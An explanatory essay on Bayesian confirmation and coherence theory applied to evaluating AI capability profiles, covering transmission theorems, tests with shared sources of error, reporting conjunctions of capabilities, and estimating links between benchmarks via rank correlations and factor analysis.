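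In the programming example, the evaluator's threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.90 − 0.55) = 0.74. The coherence of A and B is only 0.38, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This is the right result, because the puzzle test in the previous section had the same pass rates and lowered the credence in B. If A and B both had a prior probability of 0.5, B would have to be true in about 85% of the cases where A is for the guarantee to apply. If B's prior were instead 0.40, as in the example, about 96% of the systems with B would need to have A.

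The guarantee cannot apply when the prior probabilities of the two claims are far apart. Olsson's score cannot exceed the smaller prior divided by the larger, and the threshold is always above one half. If B is less than half as probable as A, no test of A can meet the condition. Evaluators often reason from a common capability to a rare one, where the theorem gives no guarantee. In the earlier example, breaking into a well-defended network had a prior of 0.18, and its score with programming could not exceed 0.36.

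The stronger the evidence for one claim, the less coherent the two claims need to be for support to pass to the other. Moretti (2006), in *Ways in which coherence is confirmation conducive*, suggests that this may explain why physicists began to take gravitational waves seriously only in the early 1960s, although astronomers had first confirmed in 1919 that gravity bends light. General relativity implies both. On this possible interpretation, the evidence that gravity bends light had become strong enough by the early 1960s to lend some support to the existence of gravitational waves.

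A more accurate test can lower the threshold only so much. If every system with A passed and every system without it failed, the threshold would still be 1 / [2 − P(A)], which is 0.67 when P(A) is 0.5. Replacing the 90% and 20% pass rates with 98% and 2% lowers the threshold only from 0.74 to 0.68.

This limit also greatly weakens the party example as an objection to using Olsson's measure for transmission. The man's attendance had a probability of 0.9, so the threshold for any evidence that he attended was at least 1 / 1.1 = 0.91, but the pair scored only 0.55. Two claims that count against each other never reach the threshold.

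The theorem is most useful for claims that are nearly the same. "Solves at least half of these tasks" and "solves at least 45% of these tasks" may well overlap enough for an evaluator to treat support for one as support for the other without asking how the test works. Claims about programming skill and security skill overlap much less.

### Support below the threshold

Support always passes between two claims when their coherence score reaches the threshold, but it can also pass when the score is lower. Suppose that of 100 systems, 35 have both capabilities, 15 have A only, 5 have B only and 45 have neither. P(A) is still 0.50 and P(B) is still 0.40, but the link is much stronger than before. Olsson's score is 35 / 55 = 0.64, which is below the threshold of 0.74 and also below the 0.67 that a perfect test would require.

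Yet a pass must confirm B, however B affects a system's chance of passing. As before, 45 systems with A and 10 without it pass. At most 15 of the 45 lack B, so at least 30 have it. The credence in B therefore rises from 0.40 to at least 30/55, or about 0.55.

The final inequality in the proof covers this case and is a better working test than the threshold. Its left-hand side is still 0.175, and its right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.095, so a pass is certain to support B. With the original figures, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.195, so support is not guaranteed. The threshold is stricter because its derivation replaces P(A and B) with the larger P(A) and counts every disagreement between the claims in full.

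Evidence can also raise the probability of a conjunction whose members hardly cohere. If having capability A guarantees passing a test, then having both A and B guarantees it too. A pass that was not already certain therefore raises the probability of "A and B", however rarely the two occur together, though it may lower the probability of B alone.

Suppose that 5 of 100 systems have both capabilities, 45 have only A and 35 have only B, and that every system with A passes a test and no others do. Learning that a system passed then raises the credence that it has both capabilities from 0.05 to 0.10, but lowers the credence that it has B from 0.40 to 0.10.

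### How much the evaluator must already know

Dietrich and Moretti say the theorem is useful because people usually know only some of the probabilities. Someone may see that E confirms A, and that A and B are closely related, before seeing how E bears on B. This answers the objection that anyone who knows the probabilities well enough to calculate coherence could calculate P(B given E) and compare it with P(B) without the theorem.

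The reply is correct. A full description of how A, B and E combine takes seven independent probabilities, and the evaluator in the running example has five. Three describe how A and B combine, and two are the pass rates with and without A. She lacks the two that describe how B affects passing once it is known whether A holds, but the theorem holds whatever their values are.

But with the same five numbers she can do better than the theorem by calculating the range in which P(B given E) must lie (0.36 to 0.64 in the example). If the whole range is above her prior credence in B, the test supports B, and she also learns the minimum amount by which it should raise her credence. Coherence is more useful to someone who lacks these figures but is confident that A and B are seldom true without each other and that the test is good.

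### Failed tests

Moretti points out that disconfirmation spreads in the same way. If a pass confirms a claim, a failure disconfirms it, so a set coherent enough to transmit support from a pass is also coherent enough to transmit the damage from a failure. For Olsson's measure the threshold for a failure is

1 / [1 + P(fail) − P(fail given A)]

In the example this is 1 / (1 + 0.45 − 0.10) = 0.74, the same as for a pass. The two thresholds are always equal, so one check covers both outcomes.

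A failure is therefore evidence about B as well as A. In the example with 35 systems in the overlap, at least 30 of the 40 systems with B pass, so at most 10 of the 45 systems that fail have B. A failure lowers the credence in B from 0.40 to 0.22 or less.

### Coherence and truth

Coherent claims can still be improbable. Suppose that two capabilities always occur together and that each has a prior probability of 0.01. Their coherence on Olsson's measure is 1. A pass on a test with the usual pass rates of 90% and 20% raises the credence in both, but only to 0.04. Transmission concerns the direction in which one credence moves when evidence moves the other.

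A more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true, because a good novel can be more coherent than an accurate report. Many philosophers hoped to show that coherence is truth conducive, meaning that greater coherence makes truth more likely, and they usually had to add "other things being equal". Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, similarly describe coherence as a property that, other things being equal, boosts confidence in what independent and partly reliable sources report.

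Two impossibility theorems, one from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and one from Olsson (2005), count against even the weaker version. In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, Olsson and Schubert (2007) take these theorems as strong evidence that no non-trivial probabilistic measure of coherence is truth conducive.

An example with invented numbers shows how the Bovens and Hartmann argument works. Two sets each contain three capability claims, and each claim has a positive result from its own separate test. In both sets, the prior probability that all three claims are true is 0.10. The sets differ in how the remaining 0.90 is spread across the cases where at least one claim is false.

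| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **All three true** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Exactly one false** | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **Exactly two false** | 0 | 0.70 |
| **All three false** | 0.60 | 0 |
| **All true, after three positive results from weak tests** | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| **All true, after three positive results from strong tests** | 0.77 | 0.79 |

A false claim is half as likely as a true one to produce a positive result on the weak tests, and a tenth as likely on the strong tests. Set 1 does better with weak tests and Set 2 with strong ones. A coherence measure depends only on the prior probabilities of the claims, which are the same in both rows. It therefore ranks the sets the same way in both rows, and whichever set it ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for one kind of test.

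Bovens and Hartmann responded by proposing a coherence ordering that leaves some pairs of sets of claims unranked. When it does rank two sets of the same size, with the same prior probability and equally reliable independent sources, the more coherent set is at least as probable after the sources report.

These results do not apply to the transmission theorem, because it concerns a single set rather than a comparison of two. Its threshold already accounts for the strength of the evidence through P(E given A) − P(E). The coherence measures in the table lack a similar quantity.

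### Later criticism

Olsson (2022), in *Coherentism*, accepts that coherence is not conducive to truth and offers a tentative, qualified defence of one of the early measures. According to Hartmann and Trpin, he now defends the overlap measure as a measure of agreement, after the Tweety example led most others to abandon it as a measure of coherence.

Their own proposal still measures overlap but corrects for chance by dividing Olsson's score by the score the claims would have if they were independent with the same individual probabilities. In the running example, independent claims would score 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29, so the new measure gives 0.38 / 0.29, or about 1.35. A pair scores above 1 exactly when its claims support each other, which removes the problem with the party example.

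Hartmann and Trpin don't examine whether their measure transmits confirmation, but it does for pairs of claims. The highest score a claim can reach with A is [2 − P(A)] / P(A), and only a claim equivalent to A reaches it. A score close enough to that maximum therefore means the two claims overlap almost completely, which is enough for confirmation to pass between them. This requirement is no easier to meet than Olsson's. In the running example, the maximum is 3 and a score of 2.65 would be enough, but A and B score only 1.35.

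They also ran simulations to test whether coherence indicates truth. They generated random probabilities for sets of two to seven claims, paired each claim with a true piece of evidence that supported it, and checked how well coherence separated the sets in which every claim was true from the rest. All four overlap measures did better than chance. The measures did not differ significantly for pairs, but the new measure was among the two best for larger sets. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which rule out a measure that is always right but allow one that is right more often than not. The result also depends on true evidence supporting every claim, which an evaluator can't take for granted when B is untested.

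Norton (2020), in *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that coherence is not a probabilistic notion and that philosophers have put it into formulas before saying clearly what it is. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to have measured coherence in the ordinary sense, but a weaker one to the transmission theorem, which doesn't depend on the term. The proof requires only that the two claims rarely differ in truth value, which for capability claims depends on how often systems have one capability without the other.

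## Judging a whole capability profile and several results at once

Decisions about a system usually depend on several capabilities. A company that wants an agent to maintain its software, for example, needs one that can both write code and notice security flaws in it. A capability profile is a set of claims about what a system can do, and evidence confirms the profile if it raises the probability that all the claims are true together. Evidence doesn't have to confirm each claim individually to confirm the profile, and confirming each claim individually isn't always enough.

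Passing the puzzle test described earlier raises the credence that a system has a whole profile, but lowers the credence that it has one of the capabilities in that profile. The credence that the system can find serious flaws in unfamiliar software (B) falls from 0.40 to 0.36. But 200 of the 550 systems that pass have both B and skill at hard programming problems (A), so the credence in "A and B" rises from 0.25 to 0.36. It rises only because the credence in A increases enough to outweigh the fall in the share of systems with A that also have B.

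An evaluator could truthfully write that the pass supports the claim that the system can both program and find flaws. Many readers would wrongly conclude that the system is now more likely to be able to find flaws.

### Unrelated claims in a profile

In an extreme version of this case, which philosophers call the problem of irrelevant conjunction, someone attaches an unrelated claim to a confirmed one. The problem first arose for the view that a hypothesis is supported by any evidence it logically implies. If a hypothesis implies the evidence, so does the combination of that hypothesis with any other claim, and the added claim "gets a free confirmational ride" (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004, *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*).

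Defining confirmation as a rise in probability does not remove the problem. Hawthorne and Fitelson count a claim X as irrelevant if, once the hypothesis H is true, adding X makes the evidence neither more nor less probable. They prove that evidence for H then also confirms "H and X". The rise is smaller, unless H already guarantees X:

rise in P(H and X) = P(X given H) × rise in P(H)

Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.30 that a system can identify birds from recordings of their songs, an ability unrelated to both programming and the programming test. If the system passes the original programming test, her credence that it can program still rises by 0.32. Her credence that it can both program and identify birds rises from 0.15 to 0.25, although her credence that it can identify birds stays at 0.30.

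Whether the combined claim seems less well supported than A depends on how she measures support. The pass multiplies the probability of each claim by 1.64, so a report that uses this ratio doesn't show that the bird claim is padding. Dividing the chance of a pass when a claim is true by the chance when it is false works better, because the result falls from 4.5 for A to 1.84 for the combined claim.

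A claim can meet the definition of irrelevance and still gain support from the evidence. An earlier solution by Fitelson required X to be independent of both the hypothesis and the evidence, but the 2004 version allows X to depend on the hypothesis. In the running example, B therefore counts as an irrelevant addition to A whenever A screens off the test result from B. A pass then raises the credence in "A and B" from 0.25 to 0.41, and it also raises the credence in B, because systems with A have B more often. The bird claim also meets the definition but gains nothing from the pass, so an evaluator must check the credence in B itself to learn whether it has risen.

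*Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that solutions of this kind fail on some measures of support and only reduce the conflict with intuition. It argues that the intuition is mistaken, so there was never a problem to solve. This dispute matters little for someone judging a system. The combined claim has become more probable, and the harm comes only from treating that increase as evidence for the part of the claim that has not become more probable.

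The same arithmetic could let a developer make a failure look less serious by describing the system with a longer profile. *Irrelevant Conjunction* extends the problem to hypotheses that the evidence counts against. In the example, a failed test lowers the credence in A by 39 percentage points, but lowers the credence in "can program and can identify birds" by only 12, because it was already low.

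### When every claim gains and the profile loses

The two particle sources in Dietrich and Moretti's example show the opposite pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each source independently emits an electron with probability 0.01, a positron with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The two photons mean that one source emitted an electron and the other a positron. The probability that the first source emitted an electron therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.50, as does the probability that the second did, but the probability that both did falls from 0.0001 to zero.

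A report about an AI system can have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator reads that a small model topped exactly one of two leaderboards, one for medical skill and one for legal skill, without learning which. She thinks a model with both skills would probably have topped both leaderboards or been too small to top either, so the report is likely only if the model has one skill without the other.

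| | Credence before | Chance of the report | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both skills** | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| **Medicine only** | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| **Law only** | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| **Neither** | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 0.38, the sum of these products over all rows. The credence that the model is skilled in medicine rises from 0.30 to 0.45, as does the credence that it is skilled in law. The credence that it has both skills falls from 0.10 to 0.03.

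If she published only the two figures of 0.45, a reader might multiply them and conclude that the model has about a 20% chance of having both skills, more than seven times the correct figure. Multiplying would have worked fairly well before the report, giving 0.09 instead of 0.10, because the skills were then almost independent, with a slight tendency to occur together. After the report, evidence for one skill is strong evidence against the other, because if one skill explains the model's success, there is less reason to suppose that it has the other.

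The transmission theorem in the previous section rules this out for claims that overlap enough. Here the overlap score is only 0.20, and the theorem would require 0.84. Dietrich and Moretti compare the situation to a trial in which each witness supports one point of the charge. Unless the points are coherent enough, the court cannot assume that a witness who supports one point also supports the whole charge.

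Now suppose the evaluator learns that the report was false, and that the model topped either both leaderboards or neither. Her credence in each skill falls from 0.30 to 0.21, but her credence in the two together rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, defend this possibility with a story about a scientist whose research proposal depends on it. In the story, a reviewer wrongly objects that any calculation with such a result must contain a mistake.

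They also show that evidence can raise the probability of a conjunction more than the probability of either part. A game master spins a wheel numbered from 1 to 10 and announces only that the result is prime, so it is 2, 3, 5 or 7. One gambler had guessed that the number was 2, 3, 4, 5 or 9, and another that it was 3, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The announcement raises the probability of each guess from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. The probability that both are right, which requires a 3 or a 5, rises from 0.20 to 0.50, a gain of 0.30, but is still lower than the probability of either guess alone.

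People often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, although it never can be. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Atkinson and colleagues develop a suggestion by Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori that people who make this mistake may be judging how much support a claim has gained instead of how probable it is. They present their extension as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. If it is right, readers who see a phrase such as "the results strongly support an all-round profile" may make the same error and take it as a statement about probability.

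### Several results for one claim

An evaluator may also have several results that bear on a single claim. Even if each result supports the claim on its own, together they may not support it more strongly. Moretti shows this by reversing the particle example. If either source emits an electron, it becomes more likely that an electron and a positron will destroy each other, but if both sources emit electrons, this cannot happen.

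In his more everyday case, a detective in Sydney suspects that a murderer comes from continental Europe. Four reliable witnesses heard the man speak English. One reports that he had a Spanish accent, another a French accent, the third a German accent and the fourth an Italian accent. Each report on its own supports the detective's theory, but together they suggest that the man is an actor or an impostor, who could come from anywhere.

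Test scores can combine in the same way. If four tests each include a few questions whose official answers are wrong, a perfect score on one test is still good evidence of skill, since a skilled system could match a few wrong answers by luck. But perfect scores on all four suggest that the system has seen the answer keys.

Moretti argues that coherence among the pieces of evidence can rule out such surprises. If the detective's other witnesses had reported that the man bought a Spanish newspaper, ate in Spanish restaurants and mentioned Spanish relatives, their reports would have fitted the Spanish accent, and together they would have supported the theory. Moretti's proof reuses the transmission theorem with the roles of evidence and hypothesis exchanged, which works because E confirms H exactly when H confirms E. He defines two evidence-gathering properties. If E confirms H and E is coherent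 enough with some other pieces of evidence, then:

- Conjunctive evidence gathering: all the pieces of evidence together confirm H.
- Evidence gathering: each piece of evidence confirms H.

Olsson's overlap measure has both properties, with the threshold

1 / [1 + P(H given E) − P(H)]

Moretti thinks the conjunctive property is the more useful one because it helps people meet the requirement of total evidence, which is to judge a hypothesis by everything they know and not just a convenient part of it. An evaluator may know that one result supports her claim but be unsure whether all her results together support it. If the results overlap enough, she can conclude that they do. But the theorem guarantees only that her credence in the claim rises, and coherence is a poor guide to how much it rises.

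### Agreement between independent tests

Suppose a second programming test has the same pass rates as the first, 90% with A and 20% without, and the tests are independent in the sense that, among systems with A, those that pass one test are no more likely to pass the second, and the same is true among systems without A. Each pass then multiplies the odds on A by 4.5, so two passes turn even odds into 20.25 to 1, a credence of 0.95.

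The calculation uses only the prior credence and the strength of each test. Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, concludes that agreement among independent pieces of evidence plays no separate part in confirming a hypothesis. His example is a woman who has persistent nausea, remembers an occasion when she might have become pregnant, and then hears from her doctor that a preliminary test is positive. The way these three facts fit together seems to be part of what makes pregnancy so likely.

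Shogenji explains the impression with a formula. For two independent pieces of evidence E1 and E2, coherence on his own measure depends entirely on how strongly each supports H:

coherence − 1 = [P(H given E1) − P(H)] × [P(H given E2) − P(H)] / [P(H) × (1 − P(H))]

For the two programming tests, this gives 0.318 × 0.318 / 0.25 = 0.40, which fixes their coherence at 1.40. If the woman remembered nothing relevant, her evidence would be less coherent and pregnancy would be less likely, both because her memory would no longer support the hypothesis. An evaluator who has already counted the strength of each independent test should therefore add nothing for their agreement.

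Shogenji (2013), in *Coherence of the contents and the transmission of probabilistic support*, argues that coherence among the contents of evidence, by one measure, reduces the support that reaches the hypothesis, although other relations among the contents may offset the loss. He also examines why people have the opposite impression, especially where the hypothesis is simply that all the contents are true. A capability profile with one test for each claim is close to that special case, so the value of agreement among the results may be easy to overestimate there.

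### Tests that share a source of error

Real tests are often not independent. Suppose both programming tests take their problems from the same public website. Some developers have trained on that website, and their systems may pass both tests without having A. Of the systems without A, 20% still pass each test, but 15% now pass both, compared with 4% if the tests were independent. Among systems with A, the results are still independent, so 81% pass both.

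| Results on the two tests | Credence in A, independent tests | Credence in A, shared problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass on both** | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| **Pass on one, failure on the other** | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| **Failure on both** | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first pass raised the credence to 0.82. If the two tests share problems, the second pass hardly changes it. Among systems that passed the first test, 90% of those with A and 75% of those without A also pass the second, so the second pass multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 instead of 4.5.

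One pass and one failure count against A if the tests are independent, because capable systems seldom fail. If the tests share problems, the same mixed result counts in A's favour, because a system that had only seen the website would probably have passed both, while a capable system sometimes slips. An evaluator therefore can't correct for shared error by giving every result less weight, and has to consider how likely each combination of results is with and without the capability.

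If every system without A that passed the first test also passed the second, the credence after two passes would be 0.80, slightly below the 0.82 after one. A smaller overlap would have less effect. If 5% of the systems without A passed both tests instead of 4%, the credence after two passes would still be 0.94.

Here, the pair of tests that meets Moretti's coherence condition gives much less support for A than the pair that doesn't. The condition's threshold for two passes is 1 / 1.318 = 0.76. The independent tests have an overlap score of 0.63 and fall short, while the tests with shared problems score 0.77 and qualify. This happens because tests overlap more when they have the same errors. The theorem is still correct, since two passes on the tests with shared problems do support A.

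More tests of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Suppose that 10% of the systems without A would pass every test built from the website. If we start from even odds that a system has A, the odds can never exceed 10 to 1, a credence of 0.91, no matter how many of these tests it passes, so one test written from new material could provide more evidence about A than another fifty from the website.

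Shared error also makes repeated failures weaker evidence, which matters when people use failed tests as evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. Two independent failures lower the credence in A to 0.02. But if both tests run the system in the same poor scaffold, 8% of the systems with A might fail both tests instead of 1%. If the results of systems without A are still independent, the credence after two failures is then 0.11, the same as after one failure.

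### What produced the agreement

Probabilities such as the 15% in the website example are hard to estimate directly, but an evaluator may know why two results would agree. Wheeler and Scheines argue in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation* that this is what she needs to know. In their opening example, two witnesses tell the police in the same detail that Mrs White killed her employer, Dr Black. The police then discover that the second witness was nowhere near the scene and repeated what the first had told her to say. Her statement therefore adds no evidence, even though it still agrees with the first.

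Before turning to causes, Wheeler and Scheines examine a purely probabilistic quantity called focused correlation. It compares how well the results cohere if the hypothesis is true with how well they cohere in general, using Shogenji's measure for both:

focused correlation = coherence of the results given H / coherence of the results

Dividing this way penalises agreement that the hypothesis doesn't account for. The independent programming tests score 1 / 1.40 = 0.71, and the tests with shared problems score 1 / 1.59 = 0.63, so the measure ranks them correctly. Wheeler and Scheines prove that it always ranks two pairs of results correctly when the pairs have one result in common and each result alone supports the hypothesis equally strongly. They also prove that if each result supports the hypothesis and the score is above 1, the results together support it.

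But independent tests that each support the hypothesis always score below 1, even though together they are strong evidence, so a low score is no reason to distrust a pair of tests. The measure also doesn't save any work, because someone with the numbers needed to calculate it could usually calculate the credence in H directly. It is more useful for explaining why agreement sometimes matters than as a tool for evaluators.

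The causal part of the argument is easier to apply because it doesn't require a coherence measure. Wheeler and Scheines draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In an expanded version of the murder, Dr Black had just inherited a fortune, which gave Mrs White a motive, and a newspaper reported that he was rich. The arrows show that the report depends only on the inheritance, so once the police know about the inheritance, the report adds nothing to the case against her, however closely it agrees with what they know. A witness whose report depends on the murder itself always adds something.

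Pieces of evidence that are unrelated to each other can be stronger still. Mrs White was also bankrupt, which had no connection with the inheritance. Wheeler and Scheines show that two unrelated causes like these may together support the hypothesis more than a cause and a witness do, even if each piece of evidence is equally strong alone.

The same can happen with facts about how a developer built a system. Suppose half of all systems are large, half were trained on detailed security reports, and these two facts are independent. Of the systems with both advantages, 90% can find serious flaws, and so can 10% of the rest. Either fact alone raises an evaluator's credence in this ability from 0.30 to 0.50, and together they raise it to 0.90. If she knew only that the system was large and then saw it pass a test that would also, on its own, raise her credence from 0.30 to 0.50, her credence would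 reach only 0.70. The fact about training adds more than the test does because the ability usually requires both size and training.

It helps evaluators to consider what could have produced each result. If a model passes two tests and the capability is the only likely cause of both passes, each pass counts almost fully as evidence. The passes count for less if the tests share questions, an automatic grader or a scaffold, or if the developer trained the model on material that resembles both tests.

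### Reporting a profile

A report on a profile should give a credence for each claim and a credence that all of them are true. The table does this for the running example, using the original programming test and the puzzle test. It also gives the credence that the system has at least one of the capabilities.

| | Before | After a pass on the original test | After a pass on the puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
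| **A (programming)** | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| **B (finding flaws)** | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| **A and B** | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| **At least one** | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The row for A would not distinguish the two tests, and the row for "A and B" would show a gain on both. Only the row for B shows that the puzzle test counts against B. A reader can work out the credence in every combination from the first three rows. For instance, the credence that the system can program but can't find flaws is the credence in A minus the credence in "A and B".

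An evaluator's credences in individual capabilities only loosely constrain her credence in a long profile. If she is 95% confident in each of ten claims, her credence that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how likely the claims are to be false together. If the claims are independent, it is about 0.60. A buyer who needs all ten capabilities should ask for the evaluator's credence that all ten claims are true, rather than infer it from the separate credences.

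Someone worried about danger usually needs the credence that a system has at least one of several capabilities. With ten dangerous capabilities at 0.05 each, that credence lies between 0.05 and 0.50. In the leaderboard example, the credence that the system had at least one of the two skills rose from 0.50 to 0.87, while the credence that it had both fell almost to zero. The same report would therefore have alarmed a regulator worried about either skill and discouraged a buyer who wanted both.

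Ten claims can be true or false in more than a thousand combinations, and nobody can give a credence for each combination. The evaluator can choose the few that affect the decision and use scores from earlier models to help estimate their probabilities. Where she has no basis for an estimate, she can give the range that her credences in the individual claims allow.

She should also list every result she used, including failures, and say which tests share material or equipment. If a developer ran two independent programming tests and reported the pass but not the failure, readers would have a credence of 0.82 in A, when the full record supports 0.36.

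## Estimating the link from the scores of earlier models

The calculations so far used invented figures for how often systems with one capability also have another. An evaluator can estimate the real figures from a table of earlier models' benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that score well on programming also tend to score well on security, she has measured a link between the two. That link holds for the models in the table, which are her reference population, and she has to judge whether the new system belongs with them.

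### Rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how far two benchmarks put the same models in the same order. Here are invented scores for five models.

| Model | Programming score | Security score | Programming rank | Security rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 82 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| **Q** | 74 | 38 | 2 | 3 |
| **R** | 69 | 47 | 3 | 1 |
| **S** | 51 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| **T** | 33 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The usual formula, due to Charles Spearman, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks and the number of models n:

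rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

The differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated benchmarks tend to give something near 0. With only five models, though, unrelated benchmarks can score far from 0 by chance, and 14 of the 120 possible orders give 0.70 or more.

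Epoch AI calculated this figure for every pair among 17 benchmarks, using ranks because scores stop rising steadily as a benchmark saturates. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a smaller difference than one might expect. The notes on method give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.

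Some pairs had only five models in common, and the choice of models affects the result. The METR time horizon column covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart in age and size will rank the same way on almost any test.

### From a correlation to a credence

To turn a correlation into a credence, the evaluator can measure each score by its distance from the average of the reference population, in standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 16% of models lie more than one standard deviation above the average. Suppose that scores on A and B follow bell curves jointly, with correlation r. For a model that scores a standard deviations above average on A:

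expected score on B = r × a

spread around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

If the correlation between scores on A and B is r = 0.73 and a model scores one standard deviation above average on A (a = 1), its expected score on B is 0.73 standard deviations above average, with a spread of 0.68. To be at least one standard deviation above average on B, its score must be at least 0.27 above the expected score, or about 0.40 of the spread. The chance of that is 35%, compared with 16% without knowing its score on A.

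| Score on A | Chance of being above average on B | Chance of being 1 standard deviation above | Chance of being 2 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown** | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| **Average** | 50% | 7% | 0.2% |
| **1 standard deviation above** | 86% | 35% | 3% |
| **2 standard deviations above** | 98% | 75% | 21% |

So even with a correlation that most people would call strong, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on A is more likely than not to score less than one standard deviation above average on B. The score on A is much better evidence that the model is above average on B, raising the chance of that from 50% to 86%.

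The calculation treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. Under a joint bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.75, and the answer is still 35%. Using the median correlation for benchmarks in different categories gives 33%, and using the median for benchmarks in the same category gives 37%.

The choice of pair can matter far more. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a correlation of 0.96 between two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Those correlations would give 44% and 17% instead of 35%. But Krakauer required only five shared models for a pair, so either figure could be quite inaccurate. An evaluator with few shared models might reasonably use a value between the pair's own correlation and the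 typical one.

The same conversion can be used to compare the worked example with real benchmarks. If A now means that a system is in the top half on programming, and B means that it is in the top 40% on finding software flaws, the original credences of 0.50 and 0.40 stay the same. A correlation of 0.73 then gives this table.

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.50 |
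| **A false** | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Now 65% of the systems with A have B, compared with 15% of those without A, so the strength of the link is 0.50. In the invented table it was 0.20, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. If the programming test is evidence about B only through A, a pass now raises the credence in B from 0.40 to 0.56, instead of to 0.46 as before.

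She no longer needs to assume screening off to know that passing raises her credence in B. The overlap between A and B is 0.57, still below the coherence threshold of 0.74. But of every 1,000 systems, 550 pass, and 450 of those have A. At most 175 of those 450 lack B, so at least 275 of the 550 that pass have B. Her credence in B therefore rises to 0.50 or more, however B affects the chance of passing. With a link this strong, the puzzle test could not have lowered her credence in B.

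All this assumes that she knows nothing else about the system. If she knows how it did on other benchmarks, her credence already reflects part of the link.

### The general factor

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, too many correlations to read one by one. Principal component analysis summarises them. It first rescales every benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed overall size. If two benchmarks are plotted against each other with one dot per model, this component measures each model's position along the direction in which the dots are most spread out. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

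If all K benchmarks correlate equally at r, the share of the total variation (strictly, the variance) that the first component captures is

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in their standardized scores. With two benchmarks and the same correlation, it explains 87%. Even with four unrelated benchmarks, it would explain 25%. A large share from a short list of benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a strong link than the same share from a long list.

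Factor analysis is a closely related method. In its simplest form, it assumes that each standardised score is the model's general level (the general factor) multiplied by a number called the benchmark's loading, plus a remainder unrelated to any other benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, and the general factor's share of the variance is the average squared loading. If every loading were 0.85, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.72, and the general factor would account for 72% of the variance.

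Psychologists have used these methods on human test scores since 1904, when Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with core language modelling.

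*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a simpler structure in a larger sample. The sample began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, and removing near-copies left 591. Models that scored well on one of the 12 tests tended to score well on the others, and one general factor accounted for most of the variance. A smaller factor linked the tests of specialist knowledge and reading. Ilić and Gignac note that in people, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores.

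Later papers disagree about the size of the factor in this study. Krakauer and *Quantifying construct validity* give about 66%, the figure in the 2024 journal version. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, give 85%, the figure in the first version, from 2023. With a single factor, these figures imply typical correlations between tests of 0.66 and 0.85, so it is worth checking the original before using such a number to estimate a link.

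*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeated the analysis with newer models and harder benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. By the product rule, any two of these benchmarks should correlate at 0.58 or more, and typically at about 0.75. The typical figure is very close to Epoch AI's median, so the two results are better seen as one finding from two collections of scores than as separate reasons to believe in strong links.

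| | Models | Tests | Share of the leading dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ilić and Gignac** | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| **Haznitrama and colleagues** | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| **Zeng and Papailiopoulos, larger set of benchmarks** | 11 | 7 | 78% |
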